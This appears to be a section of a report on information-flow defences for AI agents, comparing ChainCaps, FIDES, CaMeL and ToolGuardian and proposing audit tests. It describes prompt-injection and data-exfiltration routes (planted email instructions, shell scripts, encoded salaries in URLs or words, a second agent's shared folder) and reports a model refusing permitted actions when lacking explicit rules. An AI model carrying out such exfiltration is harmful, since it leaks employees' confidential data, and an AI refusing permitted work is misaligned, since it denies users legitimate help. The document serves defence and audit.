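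The checklist result suggests that an organisation doesn't need a specialist for every tool. ChainCaps also includes a program that checks for common errors, such as an overly broad destination or a source with no entry. If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps blocks it when keywords in its name and description suggest that it can send data. In the researchers' collection, this blocked all of these tools that could send data, but also many harmless ones.

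### FIDES, CaMeL and ToolGuardian

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, attaches two labels to the data an agent handles. A confidentiality label restricts who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how far the system can trust its origin. The integrity label addresses the confused deputy problem. If a stranger's email has influenced a payment request, the request carries a low-integrity label, and the policy can block it even though the credential is valid. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking at every tool call both whether the agent has the authority to act and whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to invoke that authority.

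Jiang and colleagues compared ChainCaps with a simplified version of FIDES on recorded runs. ChainCaps blocked 24.4% to 63.1% of the attack runs, depending on the model, and the simplified FIDES blocked 7.7% to 24.4%. ChainCaps's lowest figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which carried out only about a quarter of the attacks even without a defence, so most of its recorded runs probably contained nothing to block.

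The comparison tests a way of writing policies rather than FIDES itself, which Jiang and colleagues did not run. Their version gave each value a single label on a scale of sensitivity. Such a scale cannot easily express that one document may go to the HR folder but not to email, while another may go to email but not to the folder. Five destinations allow $2^5 = 32$ possible policies, which would need 32 labels, whereas ChainCaps stores five yes-or-no entries. The researchers accept that richer labelling systems can express such policies too.

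CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, also protects the agent's plan:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text. It has no tools and can only return values to the program.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each call.

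A planted instruction therefore cannot add a tool call. It may still change a value, such as the address that the second model extracts from an email, so CaMeL also needs the policy checks. The design works best when the request already determines the steps. It suits "summarise this week's complaints" much better than the earlier request to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, where untrusted text supplies the plan.

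Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, combine an inspection of each tool with rules on sequences of calls. Their system, ToolGuardian, examines a tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in a test environment and, where possible, its source code. It turns the findings into facts that a logic program can use. For example, this rule rejects any tool that can both run commands and access the network:

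```
deny(Tool) :-
    capability(Tool, shell_exec),
    network_access(Tool).
```

Other rules check each call during a task against what the task allows and against the calls before it. In one case, a database tool and a GitHub project tool are each acceptable on their own, but ToolGuardian blocks the agent from using the GitHub tool after the database tool because database records would flow into an outside system.

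Ravindran and Deochake tested these runtime rules on 20 scenarios, and ToolGuardian classified all of them correctly. A conventional program with hand-written checks also scored 20 out of 20. After the researchers removed its rules on combinations, it still classified all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. This shows directly that checks on individual calls can miss combinations. The test is weak evidence of accuracy in practice, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together.

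In the same test, a language model given the written policy also classified every scenario correctly. Without the explicit rules, its accuracy fell to 75%, mostly because it refused permitted actions. A model may therefore be able to apply a policy, but somebody still has to write the explicit rules.

The systems would treat the salary email differently:

| System | What it tracks | Salary summary to outside advisers |
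|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Three properties of the session | Allowed, unless the agent has also read untrusted text |
| ChainCaps | Permitted destinations of each value | Refused, if the list's outside members are on record |
| FIDES | Confidentiality and integrity labels | Refused, if the labels exclude outside recipients |
| CaMeL | Origin of each value in a fixed program | Refused, if the policy covers salary data |
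| ToolGuardian | Each tool's abilities and the sequence of calls | Refused, if the task does not authorise sending such data out |

No common test covers all of these systems, so their results can't be used to rank them. ChainCaps addresses the salary leak most directly because its policy is a list of destinations. CaMeL and the integrity labels in FIDES offer more protection against planted instructions. ToolGuardian can detect a tool that does more than its description states. Such a tool would undermine the other systems.

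### Shell commands

ChainCaps fully stopped seven of its 12 attack categories. The exceptions included the shell attacks described earlier, which the proxy cannot track. On models other than Qwen 3.5, attacks that wrote a script and ran it later succeeded about 5% of the time, and attacks that sent data out through the shell succeeded about 8% of the time.

The company could leave "run a command" out of the salary file's permitted destinations. The agent would then lose the shell for the rest of any session in which it had read the file. An HR assistant could manage without the shell, but a coding agent could hardly finish its work if it lost the shell after reading a confidential file, so it needs limits below the proxy. Jiang and colleagues suggest operating-system inspection and network monitoring.

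### Inference and repeated answers

ChainCaps, like most flow controls, covers data that moves visibly from one tool to another. Jiang and colleagues exclude covert channels and flows through the model's hidden state. The broad restriction on everything in the context partly compensates for this gap, since it doesn't depend on knowing how the model used the data.

It doesn't help when the company permits an answer that reveals something. Suppose an agent may tell an outside recruiter whether a proposed salary is higher than a particular manager's. Each reply is only "yes" or "no", and the company has approved both. A recruiter who knows that the manager earns somewhere within a range of €51,200 can halve the range with each question. After ten questions, the range is

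$$\frac{51{,}200}{2^{10}} = 50$$

euros wide. A check on one reply cannot detect this. The system needs a limit on the total, such as two questions per employee, and it has to recognise the same recruiter under another name. This is one of the aggregation bounds that Surapani and colleagues found missing.

### Exceptions that release data

Restrictions that only accumulate eventually become too strict. If the company calculates the average salary of 500 employees, the result inherits all the restrictions on the salary file, although the average may be harmless to share. The company then needs a way to release the average, a step security researchers call declassification.

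ChainCaps allows exceptions through a signed token that works once, for one particular call and the data behind it, so the agent cannot reuse it to send something else. NIST's catalogue also has several controls on such exceptions. AC-3(9) permits release outside a system only if the receiving system has specified protections and the sender has checked that the information is suitable. AC-4(9) provides for human review where software cannot decide, and AC-3(10) provides for an audited override in emergencies.

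The formal guarantee does not cover exceptions, so the safety of each exception depends entirely on the person or program that grants it. If a company has to approve 40 releases a day, its reviewers will probably become as inattentive as the Claude Code testers. The company can avoid many of these approvals by giving the agent the averages-only tool suggested earlier, with a separate, wider set of destinations for that tool.

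### False blocks

The completion rates of 96% to 100% in the main trial come from ordinary tasks that mostly suited the system. Jiang and colleagues also tested ChainCaps on harder but still harmless scenarios, and it wrongly blocked 45% of them. Starting a fresh context for each task reduced this to 20%.

An agent that starts with a fresh context loses what it has learned, as with the follow-up requests discussed earlier. But the size of the improvement suggests that many false blocks come from old data that no longer matters to the task. The Rule of Two has the same problem, so even companies that use only that rule have a security reason to keep sessions short.

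False blocks can also weaken security. An employee whose assistant refuses to send a harmless summary can copy the text into an ordinary email, where no proxy checks it. The organisation should therefore monitor how often people work around the controls, as well as how often the controls block something.

### The labour of writing policies

Somebody has to decide where each kind of data may go, describe every tool and update the descriptions when tools change. For 40 tools with three entries each, the first version of the manifests has 120 entries, and somebody still has to classify the files and mailboxes. Ravindran and Deochake likewise found that running the logic program took negligible time, and that most of the effort went into designing the rules, defining exceptions and checking the results.

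Jiang and colleagues propose generating manifests automatically from documentation and observed behaviour. ToolGuardian's results suggest that documentation alone is a poor basis for a manifest. Ravindran and Deochake tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. Given only the descriptions, the logic program rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the harmless ones, no better than chance. When it also received the tools' system calls and their effects in a test environment, it rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones.

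Giving the program the tools' source code helped less than one might expect. With the code, it caught seven of the eight malicious tools but also rejected two harmless ones, because the code revealed powerful abilities that some legitimate tools need. With or without the code, the program restricted every harmless tool it admitted, so an organisation would still need someone to decide which restrictions to lift.

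The work is easier to justify for a few valuable data sources than for everything. A company could start with salaries, customer records and credentials, and restrict where each may go. This leaves other data uncontrolled, but it is probably safer than describing hundreds of tools badly.

### What an auditor could ask for

A list of permissions shows that the assistant may read the salary file and send email. To find out whether it can send the salaries to an outsider, an auditor needs other evidence:

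| Evidence | What it would show | Closest controls |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that names sensitive sources and their permitted destinations | Whether anyone has decided where the data may go | AC-4; A.5.14 |
| A list of forbidden combinations, with a dated check of each agent | Whether anyone has reviewed the agent's permissions together | AC-5; A.5.3 |
| A map of shared folders, message queues and memory files | How agents can pass data to each other | AC-4; AC-5 |
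| Tool descriptions, with tests of what each tool does | Whether the flow controls have accurate information | AC-4 |
| Records of when each session began and when its context ended | Whether data or restrictions carried over between tasks | AC-4 |
| Records of refused transfers and approved exceptions | How often people release restricted data, and who decides | AC-3(9); AC-4(26) |

Neither standard lists these items for agents. But AC-5 requires organizations to document the duties that need separation, and AC-4 requires approved flow policies, so the first two items are close to what an auditor may already request. AC-4(26) covers recording filter decisions only for transfers between security domains.

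An auditor could test these controls by adding a fictional employee with an unusual salary, say €73,419, to a copy of the salary file. The auditor would then ask the agent to send the figure to an outside test address in several ways: directly, in a summary, in words instead of digits, in a web address, through a script, and through a second agent that reads a shared folder. If any of these works, a rule is missing or a description is wrong. The auditor should also make a few legitimate requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass the first part.

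Starting from a past result would also be useful. The auditor picks an email that an agent sent outside the company last month and asks which files, messages and web pages were in the agent's context when it wrote the email, and which rule allowed the email to be sent.
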